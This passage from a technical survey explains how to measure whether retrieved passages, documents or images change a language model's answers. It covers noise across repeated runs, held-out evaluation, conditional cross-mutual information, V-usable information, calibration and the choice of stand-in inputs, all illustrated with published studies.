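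and the difference between these is $p - q$. Random output therefore doesn't bias the gap, but it does inflate the counts of gains and losses. Take a resource that does nothing, and a question that the model answers correctly half the time in either arm. The question lands among the gains 25 percent of the time and among the losses 25 percent of the time. If the model happens to get it wrong without the resource, it still has an even chance of getting it right with the resource. A claim that the resource "rescued half of the failures" could thus describe nothing but coin tosses. If 200 of the 500 questions were like this, a useless resource would produce about 50 gains and 50 losses, as many changed questions as in the example.

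Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model take the most probable token each time, often doesn't remove chance differences between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested coding agents with and without a simulated user who gave feedback only after a failed first attempt, so the two arms had identical conditions on first attempts. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) still passed on the first attempt in one arm and failed in the other. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs. The runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of tokens, and small differences then grew into different strategies.

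Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, provide an unusually good estimate of how many single-run gains and losses are real, because they put each of 900 questions to three versions of GPT 50 times. They compare older and newer models rather than a model with and without a resource, but the arithmetic is the same. They called a change reliable if it was statistically significant and moved a question's success rate by at least 20 points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by only 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.3 percent of the test's questions and reliably worse on 8.3 percent.

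Xu and Wu then drew one run per model at random and counted gains and losses as an ordinary comparison would. They found 396 across all the upgrades and tests. In the full data, 207 of these matched a reliable change in the same direction, and 18 were in the opposite direction to a reliable change. Another 51 came from items whose success rate had shifted by less than 20 points, and the other 120 were inconclusive. The single runs also missed 232 of the 457 reliable changes, about half, because the outcome was the same in both arms.

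### Repeated and held-out runs

The most direct remedy is to run each question several times in each arm and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variance, the choice of questions and the model's random output. With $K$ runs per question in each arm,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{output}}}{K}\right),$$

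where $V_{\text{questions}}$ is the variance of $p - q$ from question to question and $V_{\text{output}}$ is the average of $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$. For the useless resource with 200 coin-toss questions, $V_{\text{questions}}$ is zero and $V_{\text{output}}$ is 0.2. One run per arm gives a standard error of 2 points, and ten runs reduce it to 0.6. Extra runs leave the first term unchanged, however, and only more questions can reduce its contribution.

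Wang compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that randomness in their output usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

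Another remedy is to run the same arm twice. Two runs without the resource will differ by some gains and losses, and if adding the resource changes accuracy by no more than that, the change is weak evidence of an effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) tests a system in which several language-model agents work out which rare disease a patient may have. It makes this comparison by removing agents that act only after the system has ranked the diseases, and so could not have influenced the ranking. The share of 624 patients whose correct disease came first still differed by up to 2.4 percentage points between runs (p = 0.063), because each rerun also called the ranking agent again. The largest difference came from removing the agent that writes up the results and, taken at face value, would mean that this agent makes the ranking worse.

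Repetition doesn't help if researchers choose questions by their results and then score them on the same results. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 runs from SkillsBench, a test of coding agents with and without skills, which had at most three runs per arm for each combination of agent and task. They selected the combinations in which the agent passed at least 80 percent of its runs without a skill. In the runs used for selection, skills seemed to lower the success rate by 16.1 points. In runs that they had set aside, the drop was 0.5 points, with an interval from −4.0 to +3.1. Some combinations had qualified through lucky passes that weren't repeated in the other runs, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

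When Zhang and Long instead picked combinations that had done worse with the skill, the average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9. The interval for the smaller loss, from −16.8 to −2.7, was entirely below zero, so some of those losses may be real, but faults that affected several runs in the same arm could also explain them.

The same mistake can make a worthless rule look useful. One rule withholds a skill from any agent that already scores at least 80 percent without it. On the recorded runs, this rule did 2.9 points better than always supplying the skill. Zhang and Long then randomly shuffled the labels "with" and "without" within each combination, which removes any effect of the skills, and the apparent improvement rose to 4.5 points. On the runs set aside, the improvement was 0.1 points.

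If an agent passes a task 70 percent of the time with or without the skill, it passes all three runs without the skill with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. When that happens, the rule withholds the skill and records a score of 1.0, although the agent's true rate is 0.7. The recorded average therefore rises by about 0.34 × 0.3, or 10 percentage points, by chance alone. Using one set of runs to decide whether to withhold the skill and another to score the agent avoids this error.

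### A study of retrieval in small models

All of these points apply to *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), which tested whether small models benefit from retrieved passages. Five models, with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters, answered 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one place. The models answered with no passages, with passages from a search of half a million Wikipedia extracts, or with an *oracle resource*, one guaranteed to contain the answer.

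The oracle matters because a model can fail with retrieved passages either because the search didn't find the answer or because the model didn't use it. Even the best search method in this study, which matches passages to questions by meaning, had the answer among its top five passages for only 16.3 percent of questions. For the oracle, Pandey looked through the same extracts for one that contained the answer's exact words and put it first. Such an extract existed for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the main results concern those.

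Pandey also divided the questions, separately for each model, into *known* ones, which the model answered correctly without passages, and *unknown* ones, which it did not. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 18.5 percent of the questions were known. Without passages, each model by definition scores 100 percent on its known questions and zero on its unknown ones. With passages, the three largest of the four models in the oracle test scored as follows (percent correct):

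| Questions | Passages | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | From search | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Unknown | Oracle | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known | From search | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known | Oracle | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

Even when given passages containing the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only 14.6 percent of its unknown questions correctly. Its score on known questions fell by 41.6 points. The smallest model answered no questions correctly with passages, although it had only 11 known questions on which its accuracy could fall.

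To find the net effect, Pandey weights the change on each group of questions by the size of the group:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = p_{\text{unknown}}\,\Delta_{\text{unknown}} + p_{\text{known}}\,\Delta_{\text{known}}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model with passages from search, this is (0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2), or about −3 points. With oracle passages, it is (0.815 × 14.6) − (0.185 × 41.6), or +4.2 points. The equation is equivalent to the gap formula because every gain comes from an unknown question and every loss from a known one.

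The counts give slightly different results from the equation, whose shares seem to come from all 1,000 questions, whereas its changes come from the 756 with an oracle passage. The percentages and intervals that Pandey reports for those 756 fit 166 known and 590 unknown questions. That makes 86 gains and 69 losses with oracle passages, a gap of +2.2 points with a standard error of 1.6. With passages from search, there were 47 gains and 85 losses, a gap of −5.0 points with a standard error of 1.5. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the net loss with search passages, but it could easily explain the net gain with oracle passages.

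Pandey concludes that an inability to use passages limits small models more than poor search does, and that the mere presence of a passage causes most of the losses. There are three reasons to read the results more cautiously.

Known questions start at 100 percent because Pandey selected those the model had answered correctly, so their score can only fall, while the score on unknown questions can only rise. If the output varies at all, a significance test on either group is almost bound to find an effect, even for a useless resource. A model that answers its known questions correctly 80 percent of the time would "lose" 20 points on a second run with no passages. Pandey reports no such run, so we can't tell how much of the 41.6-point loss would have occurred anyway. The difference in score over all questions doesn't have this problem. In a pilot with 200 questions, passages from search lowered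 the overall score of every model, by 11.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 7.5 at 3 billion and 2.5 at 7 billion. Splitting the questions into known and unknown therefore doesn't explain all of the harm from ordinary retrieval.

Pandey counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected words exactly, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. When asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, one model answered that, according to the context, it was constructed between 1887 and 1889. This was marked wrong because the expected answer was "1889". Models may give such full-sentence answers more often when they have passages, and a known question then counts as a loss because the wording changed. Pandey estimates that accepting partial and wordy answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6 to about 21 percent, which is still low. But a fair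 correction would also rescore the answers given without passages, and this would move some questions from unknown to known.

Exact scoring has caused problems in other comparisons too. Xu and Wu found that instruction-following scores fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by 0.04 points when scoring allowed differences in format. A scoring rule can also produce gains. In one SkillsBench task, the grader read only the stored results of spreadsheet formulas, so workbooks had to contain them. The skill explained this requirement, but the task did not mention it. When Zhang and Long submitted two workbooks with identical formulas, the one with stored results passed all six tests and the one without them passed three.

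Passages can change an answer even if the model extracts nothing from them, because they make the prompt longer and, in this study, came with an instruction to answer from the context. Of the 7-billion model's failures with the oracle, 24 percent were refusals. A typical refusal from one of the models was that it could not determine the answer "based on the provided context". Some refusals may have been correct, because an extract can contain the right words without answering the question. For example, a reader can't learn which country the Jutland Peninsula is in from a football article that only mentions Denmark. Pandey acknowledges such incidental mentions, though dropping the 15 percent of oracle passages with the lowest relevance scores changed the results by no more than a point. The instruction alone doesn't explain the changes. In the pilot, the 3-billion model scored 12.0 percent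 when told to use the context and 12.5 percent when told to use it only if it helped, compared with 19.5 percent without passages.

The claim that the presence of passages matters but their quality does not comes from comparing oracle passages with passages from search. All three models in the table kept 7 to 10 percentage points more of their known answers with the oracle passages. This difference was statistically significant for the 7-billion-parameter model but not for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models (p = 0.26 and 0.07). With roughly a hundred known questions per model, the test could easily miss a difference of that size. A matched control would better separate the effect of presence from the effect of quality.

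Pandey also classes 61 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle failures as irrelevant text and takes this as a sign that the model ignored the passage. But a model that ignored the passages would not have lost so many correct answers when given them, unless much of the change was random. It is more likely that the passages affected the model's answers but the model could not use them to answer correctly.

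### Larger and newer models

The result concerns models of up to 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, was tested only with ordinary search, where passages lowered its score from 24.0 percent to about 17 percent. Other evidence on small models is more favourable. In *NanoKnow*, for example, passages containing the answer helped every model.

Llama 3.1 8B itself did far better in *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), which tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions with and without retrieved documents. Accurate documents raised Llama's score from 42.3 to 98.6 percent, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.6 to 99.7 percent. Llama got about 10 questions wrong with the documents, so it lost at most 10 of the roughly 296 it answered correctly without them. That is about 3 percent, compared with 42 percent for Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model. But these documents were much easier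 to use than an extract from Wikipedia, because each repeated the question, gave the letter of the correct answer and marked it with an asterisk. The test shows that a small model can copy a labelled answer, which is a much weaker ability than finding one in ordinary prose.

Real web searches are a better guide. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested commercial models on news from after their training. With search, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 37 to 83 percent and Grok 4 Fast's from 24 to 83 percent, counting a refusal to answer as wrong. Each question was asked only once with search and once without, but chance cannot explain gaps this large on about 200 questions. The models chose when to search, and on widely known facts they did so for only 2 questions in 200. Search could therefore rarely have spoiled an answer they already knew, so a low number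 of losses in such a test would be weak evidence of how the models handle passages they don't need.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), six models averaged about 53 percent accuracy on factual questions without tools and 94.2 percent when web search returned correct results. Only about 6 percent of the answers with search were wrong, so at most 6 percent can have been losses, and correct results did little or no harm. The researchers also rewrote search results to contain a plausible wrong answer and tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. On questions that these models had answered correctly without search, they adopted the false answer 33 to 40 percent of the time. Random variation is a poor explanation for these losses, because a model making random errors would seldom give the same wrong answer that the researchers had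 planted.

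## Differences in probability and confidence

Probabilities can show an effect that accuracy misses, as when an X-ray makes "pneumonia" more probable without changing the answer. In an example from *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how language models use documents, Qwen2.5 7B judged the claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer. It answered "False" with a probability of 0.83. When it received a passage explaining that the vaccine helps prevent the infections that cause this cancer, the probability rose to 0.93.

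Comparing probabilities also avoids most of the noise from random sampling. The model computes them before it picks a token, so a short answer needs only one run with the resource and one without.

For an item with task $x$, resource $c$ and correct answer $y$, the usual measure is the difference in log-probability:

$$\Delta = \log_2 p(y \mid x, c) - \log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the difference is measured in bits, and an increase of one bit means the probability has doubled. The following three items are hypothetical.

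| Item | Without the resource | With the resource | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.58 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The mean is about +0.2 bits, and its standard error comes from the differences for single items, as it does for accuracy. But the plain average of the three probabilities falls slightly, from 0.53 to 0.52. The two averages move in opposite directions because logarithms measure ratios. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 3.3 bits although the answer remains very unlikely, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.99 adds just under 1 bit. A few items with tiny probabilities can therefore dominate the mean in bits.

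### Conditional cross-mutual information

In *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) used this average to measure how much a translation system relies on the sentences around the one it is translating. Those sentences can determine which word is correct. In "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb", the German for "it" must be "sie", because the German word for church is feminine. A system that sees only the second sentence has to guess the pronoun's gender.

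Their measure starts from *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that a model gives to the correct output. Lower values mean better predictions. If source sentences $x$, translations $y$ and contexts $c$ occur with true probabilities $p$, the cross-entropies without and with the context are

$$H_q(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log q(y \mid x),$$

$$H_q(Y \mid X, C) = -\sum_{x,y,c} p(x,y,c)\log q(y \mid x, c).$$

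*Conditional cross-mutual information*, or CXMI, is the amount by which the context lowers the cross-entropy. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but a test set of $N$ sentences is a sample from them, so an average over the test set can replace the sums:

$$\text{CXMI} = H_q(Y \mid X) - H_q(Y \mid X, C) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{q(y_i \mid x_i, c_i)}{q(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

This is the mean of the differences in the table. If the model's probabilities were the true ones, CXMI would equal the mutual information between context and translation, which is never negative. But a real model can predict worse with the context than without it, which makes its CXMI negative.

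The definition allows one model to be used with context and a different one without it. Fernandes and colleagues use the same model for both, because two models could differ in design, training or random starting point, and any of these could produce a gap. They trained it with a randomly varying number of context sentences so that it learned to translate with and without them.

The tests covered translation from English into German and French. The smaller models trained only on about 200,000 sentence pairs, while the larger ones trained first on 82 or 104 million. The context was either the preceding English sentences (the source side) or their translations (the target side). In the smaller models, the first context sentence raised CXMI the most. Further target-side sentences added less and less, and further source-side sentences reduced it. The larger models made better use of target-side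 context but hardly used source-side context. These results date from 2021 and concern specialised translation systems, so they are a poor guide to how far back in a text a current general-purpose model can use context.

Fernandes and colleagues checked CXMI against a test of 12,000 German pronouns. The test compares the probability of a correct translation with the probabilities of copies with the wrong pronoun. Context clearly matters for an item if the model prefers the correct version with the context and a wrong one without it. The correlation between this outcome and the individual sentence's CXMI was about 0.37, whether the context had one sentence or four. On two smaller French tests, the correlation was 0.32 for pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice.

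A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation. It may be this low partly because a sentence's CXMI covers all its words, while the test covers only one pronoun. The check is also not fully independent, because both measures use the model's probability for the same correct translation.

To make models use context more, the researchers replaced random words of the current English sentence with a placeholder during training. The surrounding sentences stayed intact, which made them relatively more reliable sources of information. CXMI was higher at every context size, even though there were no placeholders at test time, and it rose with the share of words replaced in training. Accuracy on the German pronouns rose from 61.1 to 66.0 percent in a small model that saw one preceding sentence in each language, but stayed at about 80 percent in the larger version.

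The small model's translations also improved by 0.87 points on BLEU, a standard score for overlap with a human translation. But the same masking improved a model with no context by 0.90 points, so greater use of context doesn't explain the improvement.

A version for single words locates the effect within a sentence. For word $t$ it is

$$\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) - \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

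*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies this measure to talks translated from English into 14 languages and examines the words with the highest values. In "Your daughter? Your niece?", the French for the second "your" should be as formal as the first. Where an English speaker says "I don't" for "I don't know", a Turkish translation has to repeat the verb. The search also showed that context is needed to choose between verb forms that English does not distinguish, which earlier tests had missed.

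*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the values for the words add up exactly to the value for the sentence. It also describes how the measure can mislead. If words become more probable merely because they appeared in the context, a sentence copied from the context becomes more probable too. A document that contains the words of the correct answer could therefore produce a positive difference even if it is irrelevant to the question.

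### Information that a model can use

While CXMI describes one trained model, *V-information* describes what a family of models could extract from an input, for example all the models someone could make by fine-tuning (further training) a particular network. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) motivates it with encrypted messages. In classical information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text because unlimited computation could decode it, but the message is useless to a model that cannot decode it.

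Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that a member $f$ gives to answer $y$ after receiving $x$. The *null input* $\varnothing$ carries no information about the answer. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big],$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

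V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is how much the input lowers the cross-entropy of the best predictor in the family.

The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value that any member of the family can approach. It is taken separately for each arm, so each arm has its own best predictor. Without the input, the best predictor matches how often each answer occurs. If 80 percent of the answers are "yes", it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. Only the improvement over this prediction counts as the input's contribution.

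V-information cannot be negative. Xu and colleagues require that, for any predictor given the null input, the family of predictors includes one that gives the same probabilities for every input. The best predictor with the input is therefore at least as good as the best one without it.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate the two terms by fine-tuning a model twice, as in the early baselines that trained each arm separately. One copy, $g'$, learns from the inputs and their answers. The other, $g$, learns from the same answers with an empty string in place of every input. They also define a value for a single item, *pointwise V-information*:

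$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

The average of the pointwise value over the data is the V-information. The pointwise value can be negative, which means that guessing from the label frequencies would have worked better than using the input. Some of the items with the lowest values were mislabeled. On three datasets, predictions tended to be wrong when the value was below about 0.5 bits.

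The comparison of a model with and without a resource usually keeps the question in both arms, and the conditional form of V-information fits this design. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the information in $X$ beyond a baseline $B$ as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X).$$

The conditional form compares having both $X$ and $B$ with having only $B$, whereas simple subtraction measures $X$ and $B$ separately. Suppose the answer is a code of three random binary digits. The question ($B$) reveals the first two, and an image ($X$) reveals the third. The question and image together are worth 3 bits and the question alone is worth 2, so the conditional form correctly gives the image a value of +1. The image alone is worth 1 bit, so subtracting the question's 2 bits from it would give the image a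 value of −1.

Hewitt and colleagues used the method to study how the language model RoBERTa represents parts of speech. Subtraction suggested that this information fades in the later layers. The conditional measure showed that only the part predictable from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on the sentence persists. For the comparison without the resource, they fill the missing slot with zeros. This is harmless here because the predictor is trained with the zeros in place, whereas an already trained network may never have received them as input.

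*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) turns such quantities into tests of whether part of an input is sufficient, necessary or redundant. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the full text held 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words alone held 0.563 bits. A model could therefore predict the label nearly as well from the offensive words as from the whole tweet. When two documents both state the answer, each is redundant given the other but informative alone, so testing each document both ways avoids the conclusion that neither matters.

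### Giving a prompted model an empty input

Fine-tuning two copies of a large model takes a lot of compute and requires the ability to change the model's weights. A simpler method is to prompt one model twice, once with the input and once with a blank in its place, but this doesn't guarantee that the model's prediction without the input is a good guess.

Suppose a test asks the same yes-or-no question about many pictures, 80 percent of the correct answers are "yes", and the model can extract nothing from the pictures. When it receives a picture, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, for a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits. A fitted null predictor would give the same probabilities, so the V-information is zero. But when the picture is missing, the prompted model might give "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.2, and spread the other 0.5 over replies such as a request for the picture. Its cross-entropy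 is then 1.85 bits, so the pictures seem to supply 1.13 bits, although even a model that read them perfectly could gain only 0.72 bits over the fitted null predictor.

In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a compromise that puts a few solved examples in the prompt. In the arm without the resource, they blank out the examples' inputs but keep the answers, so the model can see which answers are possible and get some idea of how common each is. The correlation between the values from different sets of examples had a median of 0.71, but it was below 0.3 in 23 percent of cases. The smallest model gave much noisier values than the largest. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a theoretical analysis and does not strictly replace fine-tuning.

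Their results for GPT-3 suggest that the prompted arms were far from the best predictors. SNLI, the set of premises and hypotheses, has three labels, all about equally common. A fitted null predictor would give each a probability of about a third, so no item could score much above $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. But the items that GPT-3 got right averaged 2.51 bits, so the prompt without inputs gave their labels probabilities much lower than a third.

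CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, gives a negative estimate. Estimated V-information averaged 1.16 bits on the 72 percent of sentences that GPT-3 judged correctly and −7.68 bits on the rest, or roughly −1.3 bits overall. True V-information cannot be negative. The error again came from the predictions made with the resource. On the sentences it misjudged, GPT-3 typically gave the correct label a probability below half a percent. Fine-tuning would have penalised such confident mistakes.

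A prompted comparison measures how one model's output changes between two prompts, not how much information the input holds for that kind of model.

### Three differences called confidence

When a study reports that a resource raised a model's confidence by some amount, it may mean any of the following.

- *A change in the probability of the correct answer.* CXMI and pointwise V-information belong here. This difference requires an answer key, and it measures benefit.
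- *A change in the probability of the model's own answer.* *SCORE* (2026) takes the answer that a model gave with retrieved text and measures how far its probability drops when one claim is missing from that text. Other comparisons take the top answer in each arm, which may not be the same answer. Neither version needs an answer key.
- *The distance between the two distributions over answers.* *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) calls this the persuasion score of a context and measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a p(a \mid c, x)\log\frac{p(a \mid c, x)}{p(a \mid x)}$. It is zero if the context changes nothing and positive otherwise. It therefore measures sensitivity.

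Probability and confidence can change differently when the document is false. Hagström and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B where the television series *The Crossing* was filmed, and gave it different documents. The table shows the first word of each answer, with probabilities rounded to two decimal places.

| Document | First word of the answer | Probability of that word | Probability of "Canada" |
|---|---|---|---|
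| None | Canada | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| False: filmed in New York City | New | 0.99 | 0 |
| True: filmed in British Columbia, Canada | British | 0.99 | 0 |
| Fact box that omits the location | Information | 0.92 | 0 |

The false document reduced the probability of "Canada", a correct answer, from 0.40 to almost zero. It also raised the model's confidence in its own answer from 0.40 to 0.99. The divergence between the two distributions must also be large, about 6.5 bits if "New" started with a probability of 0.01. Someone who reported only the confidence or the divergence could mistake a harmful document for a useful one.

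Choosing a target answer in advance gives the distance a direction. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) proposes a score for how far a context moves a model towards that answer. The false document would score highly if the target were "New York City" but not if it were "Canada".

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, made the comparison on a larger scale, with trivia questions and open models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each question had a document that supported the correct answer, and they used a language model to write a version with a false answer in its place. Llama 3 8B answered 71 percent of questions correctly with no document, 89 percent with the true one and 36 percent with the false one. Across four models, the correct answer was more probable with the true document than with the false one for 84.8 percent of questions.

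Liu and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The number was higher with the true document than with the false one for only about 20 percent of questions, so stated confidence rarely distinguished the two. The other 80 percent includes ties, and a model may often give the same round number twice, so the models weren't necessarily more confident with the false document on those questions. Stated confidence was much better at distinguishing the true document from documents on unrelated topics. In that comparison, the number was higher with the true document for 66 to 79 percent of questions, depending on the prompt.

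### Overconfidence and ceilings

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match its success rate, so that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. A resource can change calibration as well as knowledge. Suppose a model answers questions with two options. Without a document it is right 60 percent of the time and gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6. With a document it is right 80 percent of the time but gives its chosen answer 0.99. The mean log-probability of the correct answer is −0.97 bits without the document and −1.34 with it:

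$$0.8\log_2 0.99 + 0.2\log_2 0.01 \approx -1.34$$

So accuracy rises by 20 points while the probability measure falls by 0.37 bits. If the model gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.8 with the document, the measure would rise by 0.25 bits instead. Reporting accuracy next to the probability gap lets readers see when the two move in opposite directions.

Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained models for too long. After ten passes through the data, V-information was at its lowest for all four models, although accuracy had declined only slightly from its peak. The models had become less certain of correct answers well before they began to get them wrong, so probabilities were an earlier sign of overtraining than accuracy. The drop in V-information did not mean that the inputs had become less informative.

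A probability that is already high also has less room to rise. Hagström and colleagues found that scores based on answers and scores based on probabilities mostly showed the same trends. One exception was a group of fine-tuned Qwen models, which did especially badly on the probability score. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had made the document's answer more probable even without the document, leaving little room for the document to raise that probability.

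### Wording and length

The true document about *The Crossing* produced the same figures as the false one. The probability of "Canada" fell to almost zero with both, but with the true document this was because the model started its answer with "British". Scoring the first word against "Canada" would count a correct and more precise answer as a failure. With the fact box, the answer began with "Information", perhaps the start of a statement that the information was missing, so the model's 0.92 confidence may have been in a refusal.

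Considering several answers helps, as in *DYNAMICQA* (2024), which samples multiple complete answers with and without the resource, groups those with the same meaning, and compares the two distributions over groups. "British Columbia" and "Vancouver, Canada" could then count as the same answer if the grouping method classes them as equivalent.

Length matters because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens. If each of ten tokens rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the whole answer rises by 1.7 bits, but the average rise per token is only 0.17 bits. *Data Checklist* averages over tokens, and *SCORE* uses the equivalent for probabilities:

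$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

If an answer's two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, their geometric mean is 0.63, while their product is 0.4. Averaging over tokens prevents long answers from dominating, but it can make an effect look smaller. If the resource determines one name in a twenty-word sentence, the other nineteen words will pull the average difference towards zero. Figures in bits per answer and bits per token are not comparable.

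### Models that hide their probabilities

All these measures need access to probabilities, which is one reason much of the work uses small open models. *CxMP* (2026), a test of how models understand grammatical constructions, reads probabilities from open models but could not get them directly from GPT-5, so it asked GPT-5 to choose the more likely of two options. Such a choice can be scored as right or wrong, but it cannot show a shift in probability from 0.83 to 0.93.

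Repeated sampling estimates an answer's probability from the share of runs that produce it, but distinguishing 0.83 from 0.93 takes about 80 runs with the resource and 80 without it. Sampling can't practically measure very small probabilities, and an answer that never appears has no finite estimated log-probability. Sampling suits models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final answer is often nearly certain, so its probability after a single chain of reasoning is a poor guide to how often the model would reach it.

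Another option is to use the probabilities of an open model. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict these decisions, some copies from the listing's text and others from a null input. The text of listings created after the release of ChatGPT held 0.143 bits more usable information about the decisions than the text of earlier listings, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. The decisions were therefore easier to predict from the text, but GPT-5-mini did not necessarily select more products. The figure also depends on what Llama can learn, so it would miss any feature that affects GPT-5-mini but that Llama cannot detect.

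## What replaces the missing resource

An experimenter who takes away an X-ray has to choose what to replace it with, and the model's score can vary widely with that choice. No replacement is a neutral way to represent a missing X-ray. A doctor who found a blank sheet in a patient's folder would look for the X-ray, but a model usually has to answer immediately and may treat the blank as an X-ray that shows nothing wrong.

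| Stand-in | What it holds fixed | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The wording of the task | The length and format of the input; the task may mention an image that isn't there |
| A notice, such as "No image is available" | The wording of the task | The notice invites the model to refuse |
| A blank image or empty document | The format and, for images, usually the length | Blanks are rare in training, and a blank can look like evidence that nothing is wrong |
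| Noise | The format and length | Noise is even less like ordinary input |
| Another item's resource | The format and, roughly, the length | The content may contradict the task or suggest a wrong answer |
| A matched control | The format and length, by design | The irrelevant content may distract or mislead |

The instructions that go with a stand-in matter too, as Asadi found when telling models to guess lowered their scores.

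Several of these stand-ins are unlike anything in the training data. A vision-language model is trained mostly on questions paired with the images they are about, and rarely on questions about a grey rectangle, so the rectangle may lower its score just by being unfamiliar. Another patient's X-ray is a familiar kind of image, but its pairing with the question is still unfamiliar. Training a model for both arms, as Fernandes and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but people testing a finished commercial model can rarely do this.

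A single unrelated X-ray may also happen to suggest the right answer, or a particular wrong one. Averaging over $m$ other patients' X-rays $c_1, \dots, c_m$ evens out such accidents:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(y \mid x, c_j)$$

The average still includes any effect that wrong X-rays have in general.

### A stand-in inside the network

An experimenter can also put the stand-in inside the model, after it has turned the image into a series of tokens. Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, sorted the internal values of such tokens into 256 clusters, using 2,000 ordinary photographs. They then replaced each token's values $\mathbf{x}$ with

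$$\mathbf{x}' = \mu_k + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mu_k),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of the nearest cluster. With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 0$ the token becomes its cluster's average. This keeps the number and order of the tokens, and it avoids extreme values such as all zeros.

Across seven models and six kinds of visual puzzle, replacing the image tokens lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while replacing the text tokens after the image lowered it by 25.9 points. The replaced text included the question, the instructions and the answer options, so replacing it removed information needed for the task as well as any misleading influence from language. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore interpret the difference as a measure of relative dependence on text and image. They also made the two replacements at different layers of the network.

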